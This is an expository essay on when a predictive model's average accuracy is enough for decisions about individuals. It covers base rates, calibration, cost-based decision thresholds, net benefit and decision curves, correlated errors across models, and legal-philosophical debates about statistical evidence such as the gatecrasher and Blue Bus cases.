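# When a model accurate on average is not accurate enough for decisions about individuals

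## What an accuracy figure measures and when errors average out

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. Banks use such models to judge who will repay a loan, hospitals to judge which patients can wait, and police forces to match a face in a camera image to a photograph on file. People usually summarize a model's quality by its aggregate accuracy, which is the share of all cases it gets right or some other performance figure averaged over many cases. An average that is adequate for one use can be inadequate for another.

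Suppose a music service uses a model that is wrong 2% of the time to make a million song suggestions. The service should expect about 20,000 bad ones. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000,000), or 0.014 percentage points, so the observed rate has about a 97% chance of falling within 0.03 points of 2%. Now suppose a police force uses a model with the same error rate once, to pick out a suspect, and arrests that person. With only one case, there is no rate to observe. The police have arrested either the right person or the wrong one, and 49 correct arrests elsewhere do not help someone who was wrongly arrested.

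The 2% still has some bearing on the person in the cell. A group of psychologists had made a similar argument about scores for violent reoffending, claiming that statistical estimates are inherently too imprecise to be useful for one offender. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2014) respond that a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks. The group figure is therefore informative about a member, though it doesn't show how far that member's own risk lies from the average or settle whether the outcome will be 0 or 1.

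### The two errors and the measures built on them

A model that flags people makes a false positive when it flags someone it should have left alone, and a false negative when it misses someone it should have flagged. Plain accuracy counts the two errors equally, but in practice they are rarely equally bad, and which is worse depends on the use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where delaying a sound plane is a much smaller mistake than flying a faulty one.

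The ADNEX model illustrates the other standard measures. It estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies 32 performance measures to ADNEX's estimates for 894 women. Of these women, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the base rate, the share of the screened population that has the condition, was 49%.

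Discrimination is how well a model ranks true cases above non-cases. The common measure is the AUC (the area under a curve that plots true cases caught against false alarms). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among people to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. ADNEX did less well on this measure, with 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted probabilities. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

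To turn a probability into an action, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the model's user acts. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX put 578 women in the high-risk group, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 did not. Another 20 women with malignant tumours scored below the threshold. At this threshold, the model's accuracy was 79%, it identified 95% of the women with malignant tumours, and its predictive value, the share of flagged women who had a malignant tumour, was 72%.

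For a woman whose score is above the line, the predictive value is the most useful of these numbers. It is the share of flagged women who have cancer, and at the time of the decision the surgeon knows only that she was flagged. The 95% is the share of women who turned out to have cancer that the test flagged, and nobody knows yet whether she is one of them.

### Why the base rate matters so much

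Roughly half the women in the ADNEX data had the condition. Many models applied to individuals are used to detect something very rare, as when a police camera scans a crowd for a handful of wanted people. Suppose a model screens 100,000 people, of whom 1 in 1,000 is a true case. It catches 99% of the true cases and flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 99 | 1 | 100 |
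| Others | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The predictive value is 99 out of 1,098, or 9%. Ten of every eleven flags are wrong, although the model is right about 99% of the people it screens. In general, with base rate *b*, a share *s* of true cases caught and a share *f* of others flagged,

predictive value = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Accuracy of 99% is poor for this population, because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 99.9% of these people and still be useless. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026), a guide for clinicians, warns of this problem in screening for rare conditions and adds that predictive values shift with the population. If half the people tested were true cases, as in many laboratory test sets, 99% of the 99% accurate model's flags would be right. That figure falls to 92% at a base rate of 1 in 10 and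 to about 1% at 1 in 10,000.

A modest improvement to the model does not fix this either. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, still leaves half the flags wrong. For nine in ten flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only about 1 in 9,000 people who are not true cases.

(A 9% predictive value isn't worthless, to be clear. The flag has raised a person's probability of being a true case from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11. That may be an excellent reason to look at a file again. It is a very poor reason to make an arrest.)

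### When errors average out

There is good reason to believe that errors average out in the long run. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives an example from road safety. If the expected number of deaths a year in a region is 300 with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones, the law of large numbers lets us safely say that about 100 more people a year will actually die under the optional rule. Hansson adds that this argument depends on the large number of accidents and fails for a decision about a unique or very rare event taken in isolation.

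Over a large number of predictions, a model's errors can average out for its operator. For them to average out for the people the model is used on, each error must also be small and reversible, the errors must fall on different people each time and be roughly independent of one another, and the people who bear the losses must also receive the gains. Song suggestions easily meet these conditions. A listener can skip a bad suggestion, the next day's bad suggestion goes to someone else, and the listeners who get bad suggestions also get good ones.

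An error rate counts all errors equally, however much harm they do. A chatbot's error rate rises by the same amount whether it gives a user the wrong release date for a film or the wrong dose of a drug. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026)
leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

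An accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, between a system that fails predictably on particular tasks and one that fails at random at the same rate. Suppose a model with a 2% error rate judges everyone in a town ten times. If the errors are random, about 18% of the townspeople get at least one wrong answer, and fewer than one in a thousand get three or more. If the model errs on the same people every time, 98% never get a wrong answer and 2% get one every time.

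Switching to a different supplier's model may not help that 2%. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) drew on an audit of commercial systems for images, speech and text, three of each, over eleven datasets. The systems tended to fail on the same cases. When one improved, only about 10% of its improvement, on average, came on cases that all the others had got wrong. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a blurred photograph is hard for any system, but the person in the photograph may still be misclassified by all of them.

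Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have argued, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) recounts, that repeatedly shutting out the same people is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that this worry is mostly mistaken in hiring, because with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. They grant that if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, a candidate has a better chance when firms use different algorithms. Lending, triage and policing look much like this exception, since a cut-off usually matters more there than a fixed number of places, and Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Their rebuttal seems right for jobs but doesn't obviously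 apply to these other areas.

**Independence.** In the screening example, suppose a second check with the same error rates is run on all 1,098 flagged people. If its errors are independent of the model's, it keeps 98 of the 99 true cases and only 10 of the 999 others, and the predictive value rises from 9% to 91%. If it errs on exactly the same people, it removes nobody. The same problem arises with safety equipment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three valves that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail together once in a billion times if their failures were independent, but not if they stand in the same factory hall, where one fire can destroy them all.

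Asking a model the same question again is a particularly weak second check. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, on rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906. When errors have a correlation of ρ, *n* answers are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 answers from one model were equivalent to 1.1. Errors from two different models correlated less, at 0.591, but by the same formula even answers from 30 different models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. These were small models on one kind of task, and the correlation within a model was lower (0.733) on one of the four datasets. Better models may have the same problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap substantially more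 among individually accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

Shared errors hurt the operator too. If the music service's million suggestions came in blocks of 1,000 that were either all right or all wrong, they would amount to only 1,000 independent trials, and the error rate could easily be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%.

**Losses and gains.** Adding up costs and benefits over a population ignores who gets which. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose economic benefit to Sweden outweighs the total health risk, though its neighbours bear all the risk and get only a small share of the benefit. Hansson proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only within a fair system of shared risk-taking that also benefits that person. Drivers in a town more or less meet this condition, since each exposes the others to the same danger and each gets to drive.

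Decisions about individuals can fail on any of these points. A person arrested on a false match can lose days of freedom and perhaps a job, and later correct matches don't restore either. If a credit score wrongly marks an applicant as risky, the next lender may use the same score. The first lender loses only some interest on that one loan and still profits from the score on average. A triage tool that misses a heart attack with unusual symptoms is likely to miss the next one too, and a patient it sends home may die before anyone catches the error.

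Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) make a serious case for using such models anyway. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, they argue that benefit across a population is enough to justify a strategy based on a model, even where two equally useful models would recommend opposite treatments for the same patient. A hospital that adopts a triage rule is choosing a policy for thousands of visits, so it makes sense to look at the average. The argument is strongest where everyone subject to the policy could also benefit from it, as patients generally can, and weaker where they may not, as when police stop a man because he resembles someone else.

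### At what score to act, and whether to use the model at all

Using a model on individuals requires choosing the score at which to act. That choice depends on how much worse one error is than the other, and people disagree about this. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in several countries thought thresholds from 5% to 40% were reasonable for ADNEX. Changing the threshold trades one error for the other without requiring a new model. For example, a police force that raises the score it requires for a match will stop fewer innocent people but miss more wanted ones.

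The required accuracy is the performance a model must show in testing before anyone may use it for a given purpose. Choosing a threshold can't guarantee this accuracy, because a model may rank people so poorly that every threshold gives a bad trade-off. A good AUC can't guarantee it either. Van Calster and colleagues state that no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful, and that even good discrimination and calibration together don't justify concluding that a model can aid decisions about surgery. One also has to work out whether acting on the model does more good than alternatives such as treating everyone or treating no one.

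The two decisions interact. Because ADNEX tended to underestimate risk in these 894 women, a surgeon who took its scores at face value and meant to operate at a risk of 10% or more would in effect have used a somewhat higher threshold. Only a test on patients like the surgeon's own could have shown this.

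## Decision theory: how the cost of each error sets the point for acting

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a rule for setting the threshold for acting, based on a judgement of how much worse one error is than the other.

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives someone a probability *p* of being a true case. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative. Acting on this person is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C_FP. Holding back is a mistake with probability *p*, so it has an expected cost of *p*C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

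(1 − *p*)C_FP < *p*C_FN.

Adding *p*C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p*(C_FP + C_FN), so one should act when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is *r* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). A clinician who acts at an ADNEX risk of 5% treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who waits for 40% treats it as 1.5 times as bad. Right decisions have consequences too (a patient who needs surgery still suffers from it), so each error must be measured by how much worse it is than the right decision for the same person.

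The law professor John Kaplan proposed this rule for juries in 1968. He argued that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + D_g/D_i), where D_g is the disutility of acquitting a guilty person and D_i that of convicting an innocent one (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*). Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the formula above, with B in place of C_FN and H in place of C_FP.

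### Triage, conviction and lending

Suppose a triage nurse judges a missed emergency to be five times as bad as a needless referral to hospital. The threshold for referral is then 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6, so the nurse should refer anyone whose risk of an emergency is above about 17%. Among patients at exactly that risk, five of every six referrals are needless.

Often the nurse can also order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. Suppose the nurse has a blood test that catches 90% of emergencies and gives a false alarm for 20% of other patients. If a needless referral costs 1, a missed emergency 5, and the test 0.1, then testing has an expected cost of 0.1 + (0.1 × 5)*p* + 0.2(1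 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.3*p*. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of 5*p*, and referring at once 1 − *p*. Testing therefore has the lowest expected cost for any risk between 6% and 54%. A patient at 20%, whom the nurse would otherwise have sent straight to hospital, should have the blood test first. Similarly, if police who have a face match can easily check where the man was on the day of the crime, they need a much higher probability to justify arresting him without checking.

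For criminal conviction, the usual starting point is the jurist William Blackstone's eighteenth-century remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then C_FP is 10, C_FN is 1, and the jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In civil cases, where the two errors may be equally bad, the threshold falls to one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* interprets the civil standard of proof this way.

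(Compare the screening example from the previous section, in which 9% of flags were right. Arresting everyone flagged would minimize expected cost only if failing to arrest a wanted person were about ten times as bad as arresting an innocent one. That is Blackstone's ratio upside down.)

A 91% threshold for conviction follows from treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but it doesn't ensure ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. DeKay pointed this out in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996). Suppose 1,000 defendants each have a 95% probability of guilt. A jury that applies the threshold convicts them all, and can expect to have convicted 50 innocent people and acquitted nobody who was guilty. If the probability is 90% for each, the jury acquits them all and about 900 guilty people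 go free. The number of each kind of error depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the rest, so a police force that chooses a strict threshold still doesn't know how many wrongful arrests it will make.

The ratio might also vary by crime. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, ties it to the punishment an innocent defendant would receive. In an illustration that counts every three years of prison as one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence for murder has a severity of 10, and the threshold is again 10/11. But a four-year sentence for theft would then need a probability of only about 57%. Few people would call that proof beyond reasonable doubt, so either the scale is wrong or the harm of convicting an innocent person doesn't shrink as fast as the sentence does.

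The third case is a lender who earns 5 on a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. Here "acting" means refusing the applicant. A false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, which costs the lender 5 in lost profit. A false negative is an approved applicant who defaults, which costs 50. The lender should therefore refuse when the risk of default is above 5/55, or 1/11. This threshold is based only on the lender's profits and losses, and leaves out what refused applicants lose. At a risk of 10%, the lender does better to refuse every applicant, even though nine out of ten would have repaid.

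### Why the better model depends on the stakes

The threshold settles what to do about one person's score. To choose between two models, one has to add up the errors that each makes and weight them by cost. The standard measure is net benefit:

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *N* is the number of people, TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and *t* is the threshold. Since *t*/(1 − *t*) equals C_FP/C_FN, each false positive counts against the model at the rate that the threshold implies. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, according to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*.

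Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests*, compare net benefit to the profit of an importer who buys in euros, sells in dollars and needs an exchange rate to subtract one from the other. In their example, 100 men have raised levels of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer, and 25 of them have an aggressive tumour. Biopsying everyone finds all 25 tumours but puts 75 men through a needless procedure. A hypothetical new marker would cut the needless biopsies to 50 but find only 22 of the tumours. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%. That means accepting nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, so each needless biopsy should subtract a ninth of a cancer found from the score. Biopsying everyone then scores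 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 per 100 men, and the marker scores 22 − 50/9, or 16.4. At this threshold, using the marker is slightly worse than biopsying everyone, although it spares 25 men a needless biopsy.

In an example with 1,000 triage patients, 100 have an emergency. Model A finds 90 of the emergencies and raises 200 false alarms, while Model B finds 70 and raises 20. A classifies about 79% of the patients correctly and B about 95%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick B. The table gives each model's net benefit per 1,000 patients, in units of true positives, at four cost ratios.

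| A miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −110 | 50 | −800 |
| 5 | 17% | 50 | 66 | −80 |
| 10 | 9% | 70 | 68 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 88 | 70 | 91 |

B is better at a ratio of 5 and A at a ratio of 10. They tie at 9, where the 20 extra emergencies A catches exactly offset its 180 extra false alarms. Above 70, referring everyone is better than using either model. Two hospital managers who put the ratio at 5 and at 10 can agree on every test result and still disagree about which model to buy, and further testing on the same kind of patient won't settle their disagreement. The ranking by plain accuracy corresponds to the top row, where a missed emergency is no worse than a false alarm.

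### Decision curves, cost curves and unknown base rates

A and B give yes-or-no answers, but most models give a probability, so their errors change as the threshold moves. In decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), the analyst counts the true and false positives and works out the net benefit at every threshold that a sensible person might hold. The analyst then plots a curve for each model alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. A model is worth using at the thresholds where its curve is the highest.

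Close to 2,000 papers a year now mention the method in their abstracts, according to a later paper also titled *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023). That paper describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. One had an AUC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. Neither beat biopsying every man with raised PSA unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would want to wait for a risk that high, so debating which model was more accurate would have been pointless. In a British study of heart disease that the 2016 paper cites, the Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cut-off, so treating nobody would have been at least as good.

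Vickers and colleagues go on to argue that doctors should use whichever option has the highest estimated net benefit, even if the difference might be due to chance, because a patient is waiting and somebody has to decide. That seems right where the alternative is to biopsy everyone. It is less convincing where the alternative is to leave people alone, since no police force has to start using a face matcher before the evidence is in. (How large a test should be is a matter for a later section.)

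Computer scientists developed a similar tool, the cost curve, which plots the loss from using a model instead of the gain. At a ratio of 5, the loss per 1,000 patients is 250 for A (10 × 5 + 200) and 170 for B (30 × 5 + 20). At a ratio of 10, it is 300 for A and 320 for B. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that, at any given threshold, the same model is best on a decision curve and on a Brier curve, which is a type of cost curve.

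Drummond and Holte's original cost curve assumes that the user has found the best cut-off for each cost ratio, whereas the Brier curve treats the model's probabilities as correct. The gap between the two curves is the loss due to poor calibration, which rescaling the scores might remove without a new model. Millard and colleagues show how to draw the equivalent line on a decision curve. They also warn against adding up net benefit across thresholds, because the sum depends on how the two costs change from one threshold to the next. Decision curves hold the cost of a miss fixed and Brier curves hold the total of the two costs fixed, but the costs of a real treatment may not follow either pattern.

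These calculations use the base rate in the test data, which may differ from the rate where the model will run. For A and B, the break-even cost ratio happens to equal the odds against a patient having an emergency, so it is 9 at a hospital with a base rate of 10% and 19 at one with a base rate of 5%. A manager who puts the cost ratio at 10 should therefore choose A for the first hospital and B for the second, even if each model catches the same share of emergencies and wrongly flags the same share of other patients at both.

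*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for users who know the cost ratio but can only put bounds on the base rate. It averages net benefit over that range, spreading the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so that rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 count about as much as rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the manager expects a base rate between 2% and 20%, then at a cost ratio of 10 B scores higher on this average, by about two true positives per 1,000 patients. The measure also penalizes miscalibration in the same units. Flores and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts death in intensive care. The model was badly miscalibrated for African American patients, although its AUC was better for them than for white patients. The public data included too few African American patients to draw firm conclusions.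 The formulas become hard to interpret when the cost ratio is also uncertain, which is probably the usual situation.

*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) evaluates models without using the base rate. Common measures such as accuracy push the best threshold towards 0 or 1 as an event becomes rarer, until the model flags everybody or nobody. Nikolopoulos's main alternative divides the share of true cases caught by a weighted penalty for the share of others flagged, with a policy parameter α for how much false alarms matter. By this measure, A beats B whenever α is below about 0.6, whether one patient in ten has an emergency or one in a million. The ranking stays the same because the measure assumes that a miss does more harm in proportion to the rarity of the event, which Nikolopoulos defends for financial crises and engineering failures.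 That assumption seems hard to justify for a camera scanning a crowd, because missing a wanted man does the same harm whether a thousand people walked past with him or a hundred thousand.

### Who sets the costs and who bears them

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure, which would seem to sink the whole approach. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, answer that nobody can decide with a model without some threshold. A doctor who has no idea whether a 40% risk is high or low can't use the prediction at all. And researchers don't need the exact ratio, only a range of sensible ones. The 2016 paper has a urologist reason that nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because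 biopsy itself causes an infection in about 4% of men, and that hardly any patient would refuse one at a risk above 20%. (One can also run the formula backwards and recover a cost ratio from the point at which someone acts, as researchers have done with language models.)

This is a good answer when one model is best across the whole range, but it doesn't help to choose between A and B when sensible people's ratios fall on both sides of 9.

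Doctors have not widely adopted the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have looked implausibly far from the ones doctors use, and they attribute part of this gap to misapplication. Doctors often define a disease by the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, and the classic formula then counts that event twice. In such cases the right threshold is the risk of harm from the treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. For a drug with a 1% risk of a side effect as serious as a heart attack, the threshold is 10% if the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and 5% if it prevents 20%.

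Djulbegovic and colleagues then multiply the threshold by a number for how much the patient minds the side effect compared with the disease. Someone who minds the side effect half as much as the disease would take the first drug at a risk of 5% instead of 10%. Thresholds can also depend on differences between patients that are less a matter of preference. Millard and colleagues note that a younger man has more years to gain from finding prostate cancer early and a lower risk of complications from the biopsy, so a lower threshold makes sense for him. If a model reports a probability, the patient and doctor can apply their own threshold. However, Flores and colleagues point out that a model used at many thresholds has to be well calibrated across all of them, whereas one used at a single threshold needs only to put people on the correct side of it.

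Suspects and loan applicants don't choose the threshold applied to them. Kaplan thought the required probability of guilt should vary with the crime and even with the defendant. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), holding that courts must fix the standard in advance for each type of proceeding, so that everyone knows how the risk of error will be divided. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, went further and argued that mathematical methods conflict too sharply with other values for courts to use them generally. A defender of the formula can accept much of this and still argue that a legislature might use it to decide how strict a standard should be, even if jurors never see a number.

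There remains the question of whose losses go into the sum. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) separates the analysis of one individual's choice from cost-benefit analysis for a group. The biopsy decision is close to the individual kind, since the man who risks a needless procedure is the same man who may have the cancer. In lending, one party does the sum and another bears much of the cost of a wrong refusal. The obvious remedy is to count that cost too. If a creditworthy applicant loses 20 by being turned down, a wrongful refusal costs 25 in total and the lender should refuse only above 25/75, or one in three. (Borrowers who default are often hurt as well, which would bring the figure back down somewhat.)

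Counting everyone's losses can also work against the individual. Kaplan recognized that a jury might prefer to convict a particular defendant even if he were innocent, perhaps because he seems dangerous. C_FP is then negative, and convicting has the lower expected cost whatever the evidence. Günther blocks this by allowing only two considerations: whether the verdict gives the defendant what he deserves and how much undeserved punishment it inflicts. Deterrence and public safety don't count, and the threshold can never fall below one half. That restriction seems sensible, but it comes from a theory of justice. Decision theory works with any costs, so it can't settle the moral question of whether a benefit to many people may outweigh a wrong to one of them.

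## Philosophical arguments: can figures about many people justify acting against one?

One answer is that figures about many people can justify a decision about one person, because every such decision belongs to a series of similar decisions. The psychologist Paul Meehl defended this view, called "actuarial" after the tables that insurers use, for more than forty years. Its opponents hold that some decisions, above all the decision to punish, need evidence about the individual.

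### The actuarial argument

A parole board decides whether to release hundreds of prisoners, and it will make some errors whether it uses a formula or its members' judgement. Each error either keeps someone in prison who would have done no harm or releases someone who goes on to harm others. The board wrongs the fewest people by using the method whose errors do the least total harm. If it chooses a less accurate method out of respect for prisoners as individuals, it will mistreat more people.

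This argument favours formulas only if they predict at least as well as people do. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies in which people and a formula predicted the same outcomes, such as diagnoses, parole violations or success in a job. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, about equally accurate in 64, and clearly less accurate in 8. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. In most of the studies, the people had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience and training made little difference.

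This compares formulas with human judgement, so it doesn't establish that any formula is accurate enough for a given use. A formula that is right 60% of the time is more accurate than a psychiatrist who is right half the time, but both may be too inaccurate to justify keeping someone in prison.

Clinicians often object that statistics describe groups and have no bearing on a unique person. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die of it. No patient would accept the reply "You are unique, so why do you want statistics?" Their other example, which Dawes, Faust and Meehl had used in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), is Russian roulette. A dictator forces a prisoner to play once but lets him choose between a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded and a revolver with one. With only one turn, the prisoner has no long run over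 which results could average out, but he still has an excellent reason to choose the gun with one bullet.

The psychologists whom Imrey and Dawid criticize tried to quantify the clinicians' objection. For offenders in the fifth of nine risk categories, they gave a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group's risk of further violence and 3% to 91% for an individual's risk. They got the wider interval by putting a sample size of one into the formula for estimating a proportion. It therefore describes how little anyone would know about the category after following a single offender, rather than what we know about a new offender after following the whole category.

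So a frequency can guide a single choice. But unlike the man at the dictator's table, who has to pick up one of the guns and is choosing for himself, a police officer with a face match is choosing for somebody else and can decide not to act.

### Gatecrashers, prisoners and buses

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised the best-known case against the actuarial view in 1977. In his example, the organizers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify about who climbed over the fence. They sue one spectator, A, for the admission money. The probability that A didn't pay is 0.501, and a civil claim need only be more likely true than not. Cohen thought it manifestly unjust for A to lose. An actuary who counts both kinds of error equally must conclude that A should lose, because finding against all 1,000 spectators produces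 499 errors and finding against none produces 501.

A verdict based on figures about a group can seem unjust even when the margin is wide, as Charles Nesson's 1979 example of the prisoners shows. In the version philosophers now discuss, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, while the hundredth knows nothing of the plan and could not have stopped it. No evidence distinguishes him from the others, and a prosecutor charges one prisoner at random. The probability of guilt is 99%, well above the 91% threshold that follows from Blackstone's ratio. By that ratio, convicting all 100 prisoners is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, while acquitting them all produces 99. Most people who consider the case still think the court should acquit.

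Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as the Blue Bus Company's, and the court is willing to rely on this testimony. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts typically will not hold the company liable on that basis, even though the probability is the same.

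Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, argues that the rodeo and the prison yard create no paradox. Courts start from a particular act and ask whether the defendant did it. Each of the 501 fraudulent entries happened at its own time and place, and the chance that A committed any given one is 1 in 1,000, not 501 in 1,000. A prosecutor who had to specify which blow the prisoner struck would face the same problem. Schauer accepts that this argument doesn't resolve the bus case, where the act is specific and only the culprit is in doubt. A police face search resembles the bus case, since police usually know which robbery they are investigating.

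### What the statistics leave out

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that statistical evidence falls short because it lacks a causal link to the facts of the case. In her example, from *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night in a town where six in ten taxis are red. If the taxi was red, that would explain why a witness says it looked red. The proportion of red taxis in town has no such connection with the accident. A jury that relies on the proportion alone may reach the right verdict, but Thomson calls that "just luck", and she sympathizes with the view that imposing liability by luck is unjust.

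Thomson grants that evidence with a causal link, such as an eyewitness's testimony, may well be less reliable than a good statistic. She also accepts that figures can be evidence about an individual case. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial make-up from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant, so the figures are evidence about that applicant's case.

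The standard reply, which Schauer defended in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. We believe a witness because people in that position are usually right. In an example from Enoch and colleagues, about thirty of every hundred buses that a witness assigns to the Blue Bus Company will belong to other firms. Thomson answers that statistics may well make us confident of a causal link, but we should still be looking for the link itself. This meets the charge that she is confused, but it doesn't explain why a court should prefer weaker evidence with a causal link to stronger evidence without one.

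Enoch and colleagues replace the causal link with sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose you hold one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets. Before you hear the result, you don't know that you lost, however likely it is. Now suppose instead that your ticket had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and you read in a newspaper that other numbers won. Allowing for a misprint, there is a one-in-a-million chance that you won. Most people would say that you now know you lost. The odds are the same in both cases, but the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won. Similarly, if another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said something else, but the Blue Bus Company would still have had 70% of the buses.

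They explain the intuition but deny that courts should act on it for its own sake. They ask whether you would rather your children lived under a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that doesn't but convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that preferring the more respectable evidence to the lower risk would be a fetish. Their practical reason for distrusting bare statistics is that convicting on them can remove the incentive to obey the law. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 people at a stadium have paid, and John is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If the court will convict him on the percentages, a ticket won't protect him, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one rather than climb the fence.

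This argument counts against some models but not others. A credit score gives people a reason to pay on time if it is based on their own payments, but not if it is based on their neighbours' defaults. Patients don't decide whether to have a heart attack, so the argument gives a triage nurse no reason to ignore base rates. Enoch and colleagues accept that where the incentives are absent, their account gives no reason to take statistical evidence less seriously.

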